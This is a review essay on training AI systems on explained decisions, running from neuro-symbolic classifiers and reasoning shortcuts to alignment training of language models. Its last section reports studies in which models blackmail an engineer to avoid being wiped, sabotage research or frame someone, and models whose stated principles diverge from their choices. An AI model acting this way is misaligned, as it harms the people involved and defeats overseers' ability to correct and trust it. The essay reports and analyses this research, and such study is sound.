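They also use the Heinz dilemma, which the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg made famous. Heinz's wife is dying, and a druggist is charging far more than Heinz can pay for the only drug that might save her. Heinz must decide whether to steal it. Kohlberg was interested in the reasons people gave rather than their verdicts. Two people might both say that Heinz should steal the drug, one because a life matters more than property and the other because Heinz would be lonely without his wife.

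A machine trained only on the verdict "steal the drug" could not tell these reasons apart. It might learn that theft from druggists is acceptable. If its training data included the reason about life and property, it would have some basis for treating the theft of perfume differently. The reason does not prove that the verdict is right, though, because an engine with a different knowledge base could explain why Heinz should obey the law.

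### Inference and training

The proposal has two steps, inference and training. During inference, the reasoning engine uses what the network has extracted from an input to produce a deduction and its explanation. During training, the network learns from these explained deductions along with the rest of its training data.

Akrout and Steinbauer compare this with how parents teach children. A parent can tell a child who is throwing stones "don't do that" or "don't do that because you may hurt someone". A child who hears only "don't do that" may drop the stones and start swinging a stick. The longer version gives the child a reason that also applies to the stick.

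The following notation is a gloss on the proposal and not part of it. In ordinary training, a network learns a policy π(a | x), which gives the probability of each action a for an input x. In the inference step, the engine R derives an explanation e from the symbols s(x) and the knowledge base K:

e = R(s(x), K)

In the training step, the network learns a policy that depends on both the input and the explanation, π(a | x, e). It adjusts its weights to minimise

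−Σ log π(aᵢ | xᵢ, eᵢ)

where i runs over the training examples. This sum is small when the policy gives a high probability to the action recorded in each example.

In the 2017 design, the engine explains a decision that the network has already made. An agent with this policy instead needs the explanation before it acts, so e can contain the reason for an action but not the action. If e were "brake because a child may get hurt", the network could copy the word "brake".

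### A driving example

Suppose a ball rolls out from between two parked cars, and the driver in the training data brakes. The network emits the symbols "ball" and "parked cars". The knowledge base contains the statements that a child may run after a ball, that parked cars can hide a child, and that a car can injure a child who runs into the road. The engine deduces from these that a hidden child may run out and get hurt. The training data then includes this explanation alongside the picture and the action, as well as a contrasting scene in which a plastic bag blows across the road.

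| Scene | Explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Ball rolls out (training) | A child may run out and get hurt | Brake |
| Plastic bag blows across (training) | Nobody is likely to get hurt | Drive on |
| Ice-cream van at the kerb (new) | A child may run out and get hurt | Brake, if the network has learned to use the explanation |

The van looks nothing like the ball, so a network trained on pictures alone might drive past it at full speed. The shared explanation gives the network a reason to treat the two scenes alike. However, the engine can derive that explanation only if someone has added a statement about children and ice-cream vans to the knowledge base. Part of what looks like moral learning is therefore knowledge that people wrote down. The system also still contains rules, but they provide reasons for the network to learn from and don't directly control its actions.

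The network may also ignore the explanation. If the pictures alone are enough to predict the actions in the training data, a policy that ignores e can score as well as one that uses it.

### Licences, accidents and regulation

Akrout and Steinbauer suggest testing such agents before licensing them. Examiners would hold the image fixed and vary the context. For example, they might show a car the same picture of an empty crossing twice, described once as outside a school at the end of lessons and once as on a closed test track. A car that accounted for the danger should slow down for the school. If it acted the same way both times, its network would seem to be responding only to the picture and ignoring its explanations.

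They also expect police and insurers to use the explanations as evidence after an accident, which requires the explanations to be faithful. An explanation is more likely to be faithful if the agent receives it before acting than if the agent composes it afterwards, but the picture also influences the action. A record that reads "swerved to avoid a pedestrian" would show what the engine had deduced. To find out whether the deduction affected the action, an investigator would have to run the agent again on the same picture with a different explanation.

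Regulators could also choose which variables explanations may use. For example, they might allow a pedestrian's distance and speed but exclude age. This is a moral choice, and countries may make it differently. Gibea and Uszkai describe the Moral Machine experiment, which collected about 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people on whom a self-driving car should save, such as a child or an adult. Preferences differed between Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. Even if the explanations excluded age, it could still affect the car's decision, because the network could detect from the picture that a pedestrian was old.

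### Learning from mistaken explanations

The paper contains no experiment, so it doesn't show that explanations would improve an agent's choices. Its defenders could reply that it is a conceptual proposal and that other researchers have trained image classifiers and language models on explanations. A direct test would train one agent with explanations and another without them, then compare their choices in scenes that look unfamiliar but where a familiar reason applies. A third agent, trained with the same explanations assigned to the wrong scenes, would show whether the content of the explanations mattered.

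A more serious worry is that the agent produces its own training data. If the knowledge base contains the false rule that children never play near main roads, the engine will deduce that a ball on a main road is harmless, and this deduction will become part of the training data. The network will then be more likely to drive on. If developers record that behaviour as further data, the mistake will seem better supported.

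The best reply is that people can read the explanations before the network learns from them. If a developer finds the false statement about main roads, correcting it will also correct every later deduction that depends on it. A wrong label in ordinary training data gives no clue to its cause. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and developers would then have to withdraw the earlier deductions and retrain the network.

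Some mistakes may do less harm. If the network braked because of a shadow, an explanation that it braked for a hidden child is false. But a hidden child is still a good reason to brake, and training on that explanation might teach the network to respond to the danger instead of the shadow. The explanation could still mislead police who used it as evidence.

### Testing for an intention

A stated reason is not necessarily an intention. Just as a person can give a noble reason for a selfish act, a reasoning engine can derive a reason that had no effect on the network.

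A reply can draw on Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), who define intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* in a way that observers can test through behaviour. On their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if a different action would be just as good for the agent, provided the different action was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still want to start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

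The definition suggests a version of the licence test for the ball example. The examiners show the car the same picture but guarantee that nobody is on or near the road. If the car braked to protect a child, driving on should now be just as good. If it still brakes, protecting a child was probably not its only reason, or not its reason at all. Examiners could then treat an explanation as a hypothesis about the car's intention and check it.

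The result may still be hard to interpret. The car might brake both to protect a child and to avoid damage to its bumper, and removing one reason might not change its action. Ward and colleagues handle such cases by guaranteeing a set of outcomes together and requiring that no smaller set would change the action. Their behavioural test also matches the agent's own beliefs and goals only if the agent adapts optimally to changes in its situation, since a car that keeps braking may have failed to account for the guarantee.

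### Whether the machine would have a virtue

An agent could pass these tests and still lack a virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a virtue as a deep disposition that affects what a person notices, feels and values as well as what they do. An honest person, for example, chooses honest friends and dislikes hearing of successful fraud. A car that brakes for approved reasons has at most a small part of such a disposition.

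Good intentions are not enough either. A well-meaning child often harms the people it wants to help because it doesn't know what would benefit them. Virtue ethicists say the child lacks practical wisdom, the understanding needed to recognise what matters in a situation and act well. A car has a similar weakness if it brakes sharply for a child without considering the motorcycle close behind. "You may hurt someone" is a reason against both braking and driving on, so the car cannot use that reason alone to weigh one danger against the other.

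Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, define virtue in terms that a machine can satisfy. They do not argue that virtue ethics is better than its rivals. Their aim is to state one version of it in formal logic, based on the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's theory that people learn what virtue is from those they admire. In their system, each state of the world has a utility μ, and the value of an event e at time t is

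ν(e, t) = Σ [ Σ μ(f, y) over states f that e starts − Σ μ(f, y) over states f that e ends ]

where the outer sum runs over the moments y from t + 1 to a chosen horizon. An agent admires someone else's action if it is pleased and believes that the action had a positive value. If it admires the same person often enough, that person becomes an exemplar. The agent then looks for the exemplar's traits, each of which pairs a kind of situation with a kind of action, and adopts them.

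The agent finds a trait by generalising from a few cases. If the exemplar is honest when talking with Jack and when talking with Jill, the agent replaces the names with a variable and concludes that one should be honest when talking with anyone. Govindarajulu and colleagues call an agent virtuous if at least n others regard it as an exemplar, and define a virtue as a trait that at least n virtuous agents have. Their printed formula for a virtue omits the condition that these agents be virtuous, so read literally, it would also count a vice that at least n agents have.

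The system was tested in a small market simulation. A seller truthfully reports that one item is new and another is old, and an observer who already regards the seller as an exemplar learns a form of honesty. When asked about a third item, the observer reports its condition correctly after 3.6 seconds of computation. The simulation shows that the logic can run, but it does not test whether the observer can identify an exemplar for itself.

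Unlike Akrout and Steinbauer's agent, which learns from its own deductions, this one learns from people's conduct. Its traits are explicit formulas, so a developer can read what it has learned, but it does not learn why the seller told the truth. An explanation such as "the buyer relies on the answer" could help it decide whether honesty also requires tactless remarks at a party. But learning from exemplars could correct an agent whose knowledge base contains bad moral assumptions, as long as developers agree on whom it should admire.

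Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, objects that the formal system seems closer to consequentialism than to virtue ethics, because admiration depends on the utility of an action's consequences. The trait from the market supports this criticism, since under it the observer states what it believes if doing so has a positive value, and has no reason to be honest otherwise. Govindarajulu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained where the utilities come from or how the agent should deal with uncertainty.

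Stenseke answers the objection that machines can't have virtues by suggesting that we stop trying to reproduce human virtue and instead ask which dispositions help a machine do its particular job well. Gibea and Uszkai take a similar position on cars. They deny that a car can be virtuous or act for the right reasons, but think it could develop "functional" practical wisdom by learning from good drivers in a particular city. Such a car might merge quickly in Bucharest and be more careful around the many mopeds in Thessaloniki.

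This reply is consistent with Zagzebski's theory, which defines a right action as one that a virtuous person might characteristically perform, whatever the agent's motives. A car without motives could therefore do the right thing. But the reply creates a problem for Akrout and Steinbauer, who chose virtue ethics because it covers intentions as well as actions. If the right behaviour is enough, they need another argument for the explanations, such as their usefulness for training the agent and checking its decisions.

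## Image classifiers corrected through their explanations

Akrout and Steinbauer proposed training an agent on explanations but ran no experiment. Research on image classifiers offers evidence about a related method, explanatory interactive learning. A person marks what is wrong with the explanation for a classifier's prediction, and further training penalises explanations with the same fault. The corrections come from people, whereas Akrout and Steinbauer's agent would learn from its own deductions.

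People usually correct a classifier through its explanations to stop it from relying on a confounder. This works only if the correction changes what the classifier uses to decide, and a better-looking explanation does not prove that the correction has done so.

### What a heat map leaves out

Early work on the method mostly used heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that contributed most to a prediction. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) shows the limits of these maps with coloured handwritten digits. Each digit has its own colour in the training pictures, but the colours change in the test pictures. A simple network classified all the training pictures correctly but only 23% of the test pictures, so it had mostly learned the colours.

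In one case, the network misclassified a zero as a nine because the zero had the same colour as the nines in the training data. The heat map highlighted the strokes of the zero, which is also where a person would look. It could not show that the network had relied on their colour rather than their shape, so a user would have found nothing to correct.

### A classifier that expects gray cubes

Stammer and colleagues then built a harder test called CLEVR-Hans. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The pictures are computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes:

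| Class | Objects that define it | Confounder in the training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always gray |
| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None |

In the test images, the large cube can be any colour and the small sphere can be rubber or metal. A classifier that detects large gray cubes will therefore do well only on images where the cube is gray.

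The system has two modules. The first, the concept module, turns a picture into a table with one row for each object and entries for its shape, size, colour, material and position. Stammer and colleagues trained this module beforehand on similar pictures labelled with all these properties. The second module reads the table and outputs the picture's class.

They call the second module a "reasoning module", but it is a neural network and contains no rules. Its explanations come from integrated gradients, a feature attribution method that scores each entry in the table. The method starts from a table of zeros and raises all the entries together to their actual values. The score for entry j is

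e(j) = z(j) × ∫ ∂g(αz)/∂z(j) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

where z is the table and g is the network's output for the class. The integral is the average sensitivity of the output to entry j along the way. The result is a list of scores, such as a high score for "gray" in the row for the cube, and not a proof tree.

A user corrects the scores with a mask A, which has a 1 for each entry that should matter and a 0 for every other entry. Training then minimises

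classification loss + (λ/N) Σ (A(i, j) − e(i, j))²

where the sum runs over all N pictures i and all entries j, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The following scores for one cube are invented:

| Entry | Mask | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Cube | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Gray | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The penalty for these three entries falls from 0.49 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 1.21 to 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06.

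### Results with complete corrections

The test pictures provide a check independent of the attribution method, because a classifier that still relies on gray will get many of them wrong. The table shows accuracy, averaged over five runs, on new pictures with the confounders and on test pictures without them.

| Model | With confounders | Without confounders |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 99.6% | 70.3% |
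| Plain network, corrected heat maps | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Two modules | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| Two modules, corrected symbolic explanations | 100.0% | 91.3% |

Correcting the heat maps made the plain network focus on the right objects but barely improved its accuracy. A mask over a gray cube covers both its colour and its shape, so it can't exclude one and keep the other. Named symbols alone did not prevent the problem either. The uncorrected two-module system lost 17 points of accuracy when the confounders disappeared, and correcting its explanations recovered more than half of that loss. Some of the remaining errors came from the concept module. When Stammer and colleagues gave the second module perfect tables, it reached almost perfect accuracy after correction.

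Correcting heat maps worked better on CLEVR-Hans7, a version with seven classes, where it raised the plain network's accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%. The two-module system's accuracy rose from 91.0% to 95.0%.

In these experiments, a program simulated the user and derived every mask from the true class definitions, so the corrected system received the answers in a form the uncorrected one never saw. A real user who knew the definitions this well could write them down as rules, and a reasoning engine could apply them to the table without further training. The method would be more useful to someone who does not know the full definition of a class but can see that one feature is irrelevant.

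### A single rule against gray

In one experiment closer to that situation, the simulated user gave only one piece of feedback for all pictures, which was never to use the colour gray. The penalty here is the squared sensitivity of the output to the "gray" entries. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, which is good evidence that the network had relied on gray and now did so much less.

However, accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The classes are the same size, so the average for the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. The rule removed one wrong reason for a classification without supplying the right ones. The results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of more than eight points for class 1.

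### Comparing a classifier's scores with an expert's graph

Another way to obtain corrections is to ask experts for general knowledge once and have a program compare every explanation with it. *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to 1,092 photographs of historic façades in four styles: Hispanic-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance and Baroque. Art historians supplied a knowledge graph that links 14 architectural elements to the styles they are typical of. For example, it links the horseshoe arch to the Hispanic-Muslim style and the pointed arch to the Gothic.

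The system first runs a detector that finds the elements in a photograph. A small neural network then predicts the style from the detected elements, and SHAP scores how much each element counted for or against each style. The graph assigns a value K of 1 if an element is typical of a style and −1 if it is not. For each element that the detector finds, the mismatch between the graph and the SHAP score s is

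β = max(0, −K × s)

If a horseshoe arch scores 0.3 in favour of Gothic, the mismatch is max(0, 0.3) = 0.3. If it scores −0.3, the score agrees with the graph and the mismatch is 0.

The training procedure, SHAP-backprop, uses these mismatches to adjust the detector. In each round of training, it trains the style classifier, computes the SHAP scores and multiplies the detector's loss by a weight. The weight is either linear, 1 + β, or exponential, e^β. It can apply to each detected element separately, or the largest weight in a photograph can apply to the whole photograph. For the horseshoe arch above, the linear weight would be 1.3.

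This corrects the classifier only indirectly, through the detector. A better detector should help if the classifier associates horseshoe arches with Gothic because the detector often mistakes pointed arches for horseshoe ones. It is less clear why training the detector harder would remove an odd association that the classifier learned from correct detections. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues mention penalising the classifier instead, but did not try it.

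They measured agreement with the experts by drawing a graph from the SHAP scores for each test photograph and counting the links that conflict with the experts' graph, so a lower count is better.

| Training | Accuracy | Wrong links |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.8% | 0.93 |
| Linear weight, per element | 86.3% | 0.69 |
| Linear weight, per photograph | 87.2% | 0.55 |
| Exponential weight, per element | 88.6% | 1.16 |
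| Exponential weight, per photograph | 88.6% | 1.09 |

The linear weights brought the scores closer to the graph, but their effect on accuracy is too small to interpret. The rise from 86.8% to 87.2% amounts to roughly one photograph in a test set of about 218. The two most accurate versions agreed less with the experts than standard training did. Switching to another detector raised accuracy to 90.4% without SHAP-backprop.

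Agreement with the graph is also weaker evidence than the CLEVR-Hans results, because the experiment had no test set with a known confounder removed and SHAP scores can misrepresent which feature decided a case. The experiment shows that training can make a classifier's SHAP scores look more like an expert's knowledge, but not that the classifier relies on better features as a result.

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues also tried classifying the photographs from the graph alone, by adding up the detected elements typical of each style. This method classified only 54.8% of them correctly. One likely reason is that rounded arches, portholes and lintelled doorways, which together make up 43% of the elements in the collection, are typical of both Renaissance and Baroque. Knowledge that is good enough to check an explanation may therefore be too coarse to classify an image.

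### Why a penalty on explanations can fail

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that adding an explanation penalty to the usual loss often works no better than training on labels alone. One reason they give is that attribution scores are an unreliable guide to what a network uses, so penalizing the scores may not change what the network uses. The other is that the two parts of the loss can push the network's weights in opposite directions, which may cause training to stall or settle on a poor compromise. The negligible gain from correcting heat maps on CLEVR-Hans3 is consistent with this argument, although the gain on CLEVR-Hans7 suggests that such penalties do not always fail.

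Their alternative uses no attribution scores. An expert marks the region of each training picture that contains the reason for its label, and training alternates between two stages:

1. The whole network learns from the labels as usual.
2. A program blacks out everything except the marked region and records the features that the early layers extract from what is left. It then adjusts a single added layer so that the features of the full picture, after passing through this layer, resemble those of the marked region.

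The second stage changes only the added layer, which keeps it from undoing what the early layers learned in the first.

Tao and Shokri tested whether networks had learned the intended reason by giving them new pictures in which only that reason remained. Some networks learned to tell drawings of foxes with triangular heads from drawings of cats with round heads, and then had to tell plain triangles from plain circles. Others learned to tell whether a triangle pointed up or down, and then had to judge pentagons cut from the middle of triangles. The table gives average accuracy over 30 networks, and guessing would score 50%.

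| Training pictures | Labels only | Explanation penalty | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 foxes and cats | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| 1,000 foxes and cats | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |
| 1,000, of which 90% cats | 83.4% | 82.4% | 82.5% |
| 10 triangles | 56.1% | 56.5% | 71.0% |
| 100 triangles | 67.3% | 60.5% | 85.5% |

The two-stage method clearly helped when there were few training pictures. For the foxes and cats, its advantage over training on labels alone was smaller with 1,000 pictures than with 50, and it disappeared when 90% of the 1,000 were cats. The tasks were very simple, with two classes each, and the only real photographs in the study show two bird species that differ in beak size. Like heat maps, the method does not let an expert who marks a gray cube indicate that its shape matters but its colour does not.

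### Correct decisions from the wrong symbols

A correction such as "never use gray" relies on the symbol "gray" responding to gray objects. This was a safe assumption in CLEVR-Hans because the concept module was trained on labelled properties. Such labels are expensive, so developers often train a neuro-symbolic system only on the final decisions and rely on the rules to give the symbols their meaning.

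Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain how this can go wrong. A reasoning shortcut occurs when a system makes accurate predictions and obeys its rules although its symbols do not mean what their names suggest. One case is the driving system described by Marra and colleagues, whose "red light" symbol also covers pedestrians. Another is a system that has simply swapped the two symbols. Suppose its rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and to go otherwise:

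| What is in the scene | Symbols the network emits | Decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop | Stop |
| Red light only | Pedestrian | Stop | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop |

The decision is right in every possible case, but when a pedestrian steps out, the proof tree will wrongly show that the car stopped for a red light.

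The swap, like the broader symbol, becomes dangerous in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights. The network outputs "red light" when there is a pedestrian but no red light, so the engine concludes that the ambulance may go. The ambulance also stops at a red light when the road is empty.

A formal proof that the car always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is active would likewise say nothing about people on the road.

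### Why more data does not help

A confounder like the gray cube shows up as soon as the test pictures include cubes of other colours. But no such test would reveal the swapped symbols, because the decisions are correct in all four rows of the table. Marconato and colleagues prove that the problem can persist even with unlimited data.

Let f be the function that turns a picture into symbols and β the rules that turn symbols into a decision. Training on decisions rewards any f for which β(f(x)) is correct for every picture x. Suppose two different sets of symbols, c and c′, lead to the same decision, so that β(c) = β(c′). Then a function that outputs c′ wherever the correct f outputs c, and otherwise matches f, makes the same decisions and fits the training data equally well.

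The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough to learn either function. It shows only that the decisions give no reason to prefer the right one, not that training will produce the wrong one. Marconato and colleagues cite many studies in which shortcuts did appear. They add that a shortcut is harmless if users need only correct decisions under the original rules. It matters when somebody reuses the symbols or reads them as an explanation, and the 2017 design is meant to provide explanations.

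### Checking a set of rules for shortcuts

Developers can look for shortcuts before training by asking whether the rules allow more than one assignment of names to symbols. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, work through a network with four outputs that should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules state only that the first and fourth digits add up to 3 and that the second and third do too. If each digit belongs to exactly one output, eight assignments satisfy both rules:

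| Assignments in which the first output is 0 or 3 | Assignments in which the first output is 1 or 2 |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 (intended) | 1, 0, 3, 2 |
| 0, 2, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 0, 2 |
| 3, 1, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 3, 1 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2, 3, 0, 1 |

Seven of the eight assignments are shortcuts. If a person confirms that the first output stands for 0, only the first two assignments in the left column remain. If they then confirm that the second output stands for 1, only the intended assignment remains. Two labels are enough to determine what all four symbols stand for, so developers may not need to label everything.

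Swapping pairs of names and checking whether the rules still hold would expose the shortcut in the driving example, but it can miss others. Suppose three outputs should stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each to be one more than the last, with 0 following 2. No swap satisfies these rules, but shifting every name by one place does, giving 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1.

Takemura and colleagues prove that a complete check is hard in general. A single shortcut shows that the rules are ambiguous, and a computer can verify it quickly. Establishing that none exists is coNP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every set of rules. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, and finding the smallest set of additional facts that removes them is NP-hard. These are worst-case results, and particular sets of rules may be easy to check.

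A search program took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmark tasks. Requiring every name to belong to exactly one output removed all the shortcuts in two of the tasks. In both driving tasks, the search reached its limit of 10,000 shortcuts, but it used only a few artificial examples for these tasks, so the full training data might rule out many of them.

A repair program then added one fact per round, each fixing the meaning of one output. One driving task needed 21 facts, one for each output, which amounts to labelling every symbol. The program had not succeeded on the other driving task after 100 rounds, which is puzzling because that task also has 21 outputs and each round should fix one more.

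### Training that resists shortcuts

Other work changes how the rules influence training. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) connect each output of a network to one logical statement and write all the rules into a matrix. The system can then calculate how strongly the outputs violate each rule and adjust the network directly to reduce those violations.

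The first test removed the labels from all pictures of the digit 6 and supplied the rule that a picture shows a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule without learning anything about sixes if it never classifies an upside-down picture as a 9. Semantic Loss, an earlier method, did this for every upside-down six and recognised none of the sixes. The new method recognised 92.3% of them, though another existing system, DeepStochLog, reached 97.7%. On a second collection of handwritten digits, the figures were only 42.4% and 56.6%, respectively.

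In the second test, the network saw pairs of pictures of digits from 0 to 4 with their sums, but only for four combinations: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. These sums determine 0 and 1 but not 2, 3 and 4. For example, a network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 still gets 5 and 6 for the last two sums. The table shows how the accuracy of two systems on individual digits changed as Takemura and Inoue added more sums. One of them, NeurASP, is an earlier system that combines a network with answer set programming.

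| Sums in training | New method | NeurASP |
|---|---|---|
| The original four | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Also 0 + 2 | 68.3% | 97.4% |
| Also 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | 80.1% | 91.7% |
| Also 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | 81.8% | 99.4% |
| Also 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 | 99.5% | 99.3% |

With the original sums, which leave 2, 3 and 4 ambiguous, both systems scored about what a network would score if it recognised only 0 and 1. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 removes the ambiguity, because it fixes the meaning of 2, and the two larger sums then fix 3 and 4. Even with this addition, the new method classified only 68.3% of the digits correctly. It needed two more sums, both logically redundant, to come close to perfect accuracy. Three of the other systems stayed below 20% throughout, even with all seven sums.

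A network may therefore fail to learn what each symbol means even when the rules allow only one meaning. Takemura and Inoue tested their method only on handwritten digits, so it is not known whether the method would teach a driving system to tell pedestrians from red lights.

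## Language models trained on reasons as well as behaviour

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the largest test so far of Akrout and Steinbauer's idea that a machine should learn ethics from explained decisions. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained versions of its language model Claude on good behaviour, varying how much they explained the reasons for it. These models have no separate reasoning engine, and the reasons are text written by a language model, without a knowledge base or proof tree to support them. The results are therefore evidence about Akrout and Steinbauer's training step, not their whole design.

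### Fictional dilemmas as tests

In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in invented situations where misconduct would serve their goals. In one, a model that handles email has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the messages that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The model can accept the decision, object openly or blackmail Kyle. In two other tests, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

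Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, had an average misconduct rate of 22% over the three tests. They think the main cause was that its safety training consisted mostly of conversations, whereas the dilemmas require a model to act on its own with tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model may fall back on what it learned from general text, including science fiction about hostile AI. In support of this, they found that misconduct was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

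### Good behaviour with and without reasons

The first remedy was to train the model on good behaviour in similar dilemmas. Claude generated the dilemmas and the responses, and a language model judge filtered out responses that took the unethical option. Training on the remaining transcripts, about 10,000 of them, lowered the rate of misconduct only to 15%, even though the transcripts showed the right behaviour in situations much like the tests.

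The researchers then generated new responses using extra instructions. The most effective instruction told Claude to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception and argue openly against unjust rules, but to leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instructions before training, so the model learned only from the dilemmas and the responses. Like the earlier responses, the new ones avoided misconduct, but they contained more ethical reasoning, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

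In another set of transcripts, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. In one, a security specialist for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval, because attackers are exploiting the time approval takes. Claude declines to name a figure. It asks what caused an earlier automated response to cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests allowing fast automatic action only where the effects are small and easy to reverse.

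| Additional training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with more ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Three million tokens of advice thus worked as well as a training set about 28 times larger. The advice also produced the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of misconduct. The broader result matters because training on copies of a test can improve the test score without improving much else. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the artificial dilemmas, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

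### Whether the reasons made the difference

The drop from 15% to 3% doesn't isolate the effect of including reasons, because the first set of responses also contained some. In a published example, Claude refuses to sabotage a rival system for inspecting boats because doing so "would compromise my integrity". The extra instruction also encouraged particular attitudes, such as deference to people, which may have helped regardless of how fully the responses explained them.

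The method for producing the advice raises a similar doubt. Claude was first told to draft each answer following its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. It then reread the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely lower than with no additional training. The drafts presumably gave reasons too, so including reasons was not enough. Rewriting may have improved either the reasons or the advice itself.

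Researchers could separate these effects by swapping the explanations between cases while keeping the decisions and response lengths the same. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of their comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every set, which rules out the number of examples as the cause but not their quality.

Some of their other improvements were unrelated to reasons. Adding tool descriptions and longer, more varied instructions to the training conversations made the model improve faster on the dilemmas, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations.

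In these experiments, "reasoning" means only the explanation that the user sees, because the researchers had turned off the separate thinking that Claude can write before an answer. The explanation can affect Claude's decision only if Claude writes it before stating the decision.

### Teaching principles through documents

Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the principles before the examples. They had Claude write blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents about its constitution, as well as stories that narrate an AI's good behaviour and its reasons for it. Training on a large collection of these cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, which makes a model's highly scored responses more likely.

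Li and colleagues developed a similar method called model spec midtraining. A model spec is a document like Claude's constitution. Midtraining comes between training on general text and training on example conversations. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on two openly available Qwen models that Li and colleagues had trained. The table shows how often the models misbehaved in dilemmas like Anthropic's.

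| Training | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 50.9% | 67.4% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 14.0% | 47.9% |
| Documents, then the same examples | 10.7% | 3.3% |

The documents helped Qwen2.5 a lot but made little difference to Qwen3, which had already improved a lot from the examples. The benefit was also fragile. When Baines and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 themselves and replaced 2% of the examples with ones that violated the spec, misconduct rose from 6% to 31%, still below the 65% they measured without the documents. When they replaced 20%, it rose to 67%.

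They examined the problem more closely in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. A charter requires it to choose fairly among the qualified crews, for example by favouring the one with the fewest voyages that year. The AI could instead maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. One model read documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another read about dispatchers who pursue profit. Both then learned from the same 8,192 examples, in which the right crew under the charter was also the most profitable one.

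In new cases where the two aims conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Both had learned from identical behaviour, so the difference came from the documents. This supports the idea that reasons can determine how a model generalises when the examples fit more than one aim. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the first model followed the charter 13% of the time.

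In conversation, however, that model described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would have revealed little about how it made decisions. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its written reasoning but still chose the cheapest crew.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents could teach rules that the examples never showed. The examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in a large model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain shrank when the documents only described these two clauses without working through cases, so some of the benefit came from demonstrations inside the documents. This is some evidence against the view that principles matter more than demonstrations. However, the setting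 was simple, and the researchers ran most conditions only once. They also expect that AI companies have better methods than the published ones.

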